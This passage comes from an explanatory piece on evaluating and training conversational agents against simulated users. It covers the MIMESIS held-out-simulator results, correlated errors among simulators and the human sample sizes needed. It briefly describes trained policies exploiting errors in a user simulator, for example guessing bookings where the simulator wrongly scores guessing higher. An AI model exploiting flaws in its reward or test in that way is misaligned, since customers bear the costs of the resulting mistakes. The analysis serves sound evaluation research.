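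The other proposal is to release the new policy to some users, record their reactions and retrain the simulator on them. Suppose the original simulator assumes that every customer notices a mistake, and training produces a policy that guesses like B. If the airline tries it on 1,000 customers, about 200 will get the wrong booking and about 100 of those will object, which gives an estimate of 0.5 for $c$ with a standard error of 3.5 points. In the corrected simulator, guessing no longer scores higher than asking. The new data is especially useful because training has led the policy to the situations where the simulator was wrong. However, about 100 customers will have missed the flight they wanted, and the airline may have to repeat the process when the retrained policy exploits another error in the simulator.

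### Nine simulated users and no people

*MIMESIS*, from October 2026, shows what a test with held-out simulators can reveal and where it stops being informative. The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter simulator on human conversations and on users' own accounts of what they were thinking. They then trained it further to show 13 awkward behaviours, such as adding requirements late or not answering a clarifying question. They trained one agent with this simulator and another with GPT-5.5 as the user, and tested both in eight environments with nine simulated users that neither agent had encountered in training.

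The agent trained with the new simulator did better with all nine. It averaged 29.5, compared with 26.1 for the other agent, and its lead ranged from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. This consistent lead is good evidence that the agent did not just learn the quirks of one simulator. Adding the coaching notes mentioned earlier raised its average to 31.1.

It is much weaker evidence that people would prefer the agent, because none took part and the nine simulators are not independent. Osim-8B, one of the nine, comes from the *ODYSSIM* project, whose collection of human conversations and training tasks also went into the new simulator. Five others are general-purpose assistants playing a user. Models of that kind tend to make the same mistakes. With GPT-5.5 as the assistant on τ-bench, three of them produced success rates between 82.4% and 84.4%, while the reported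 rate with real users was 63.6%. (That human figure is identical to the one that Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured for GPT-5.2. If it comes from their conversations, part of the gap is due to a better assistant.)

Agreement among simulators counts for less when they share errors. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two simulators' errors in comparing the same pair of policies. Averaging over $m$ simulators then reduces the error only as much as averaging over

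$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. If $\rho$ were 0.6, nine simulators would be worth about 1.6. Nobody has measured $\rho$ for these nine.

A shared error can make all nine wrong. If none of them ever left the conversation because the agent asked a question, they could all prefer an agent that asks to one that guesses, even if the guessing agent would serve real customers better. Such agreement was misleading in practice when the five simulators all preferred the role-player's assistant to the untrained one and people did not.

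If the scores were success rates, checking the result with people would take about 1,400 conversations with each agent to distinguish 26.1% from 29.5% at two standard errors.
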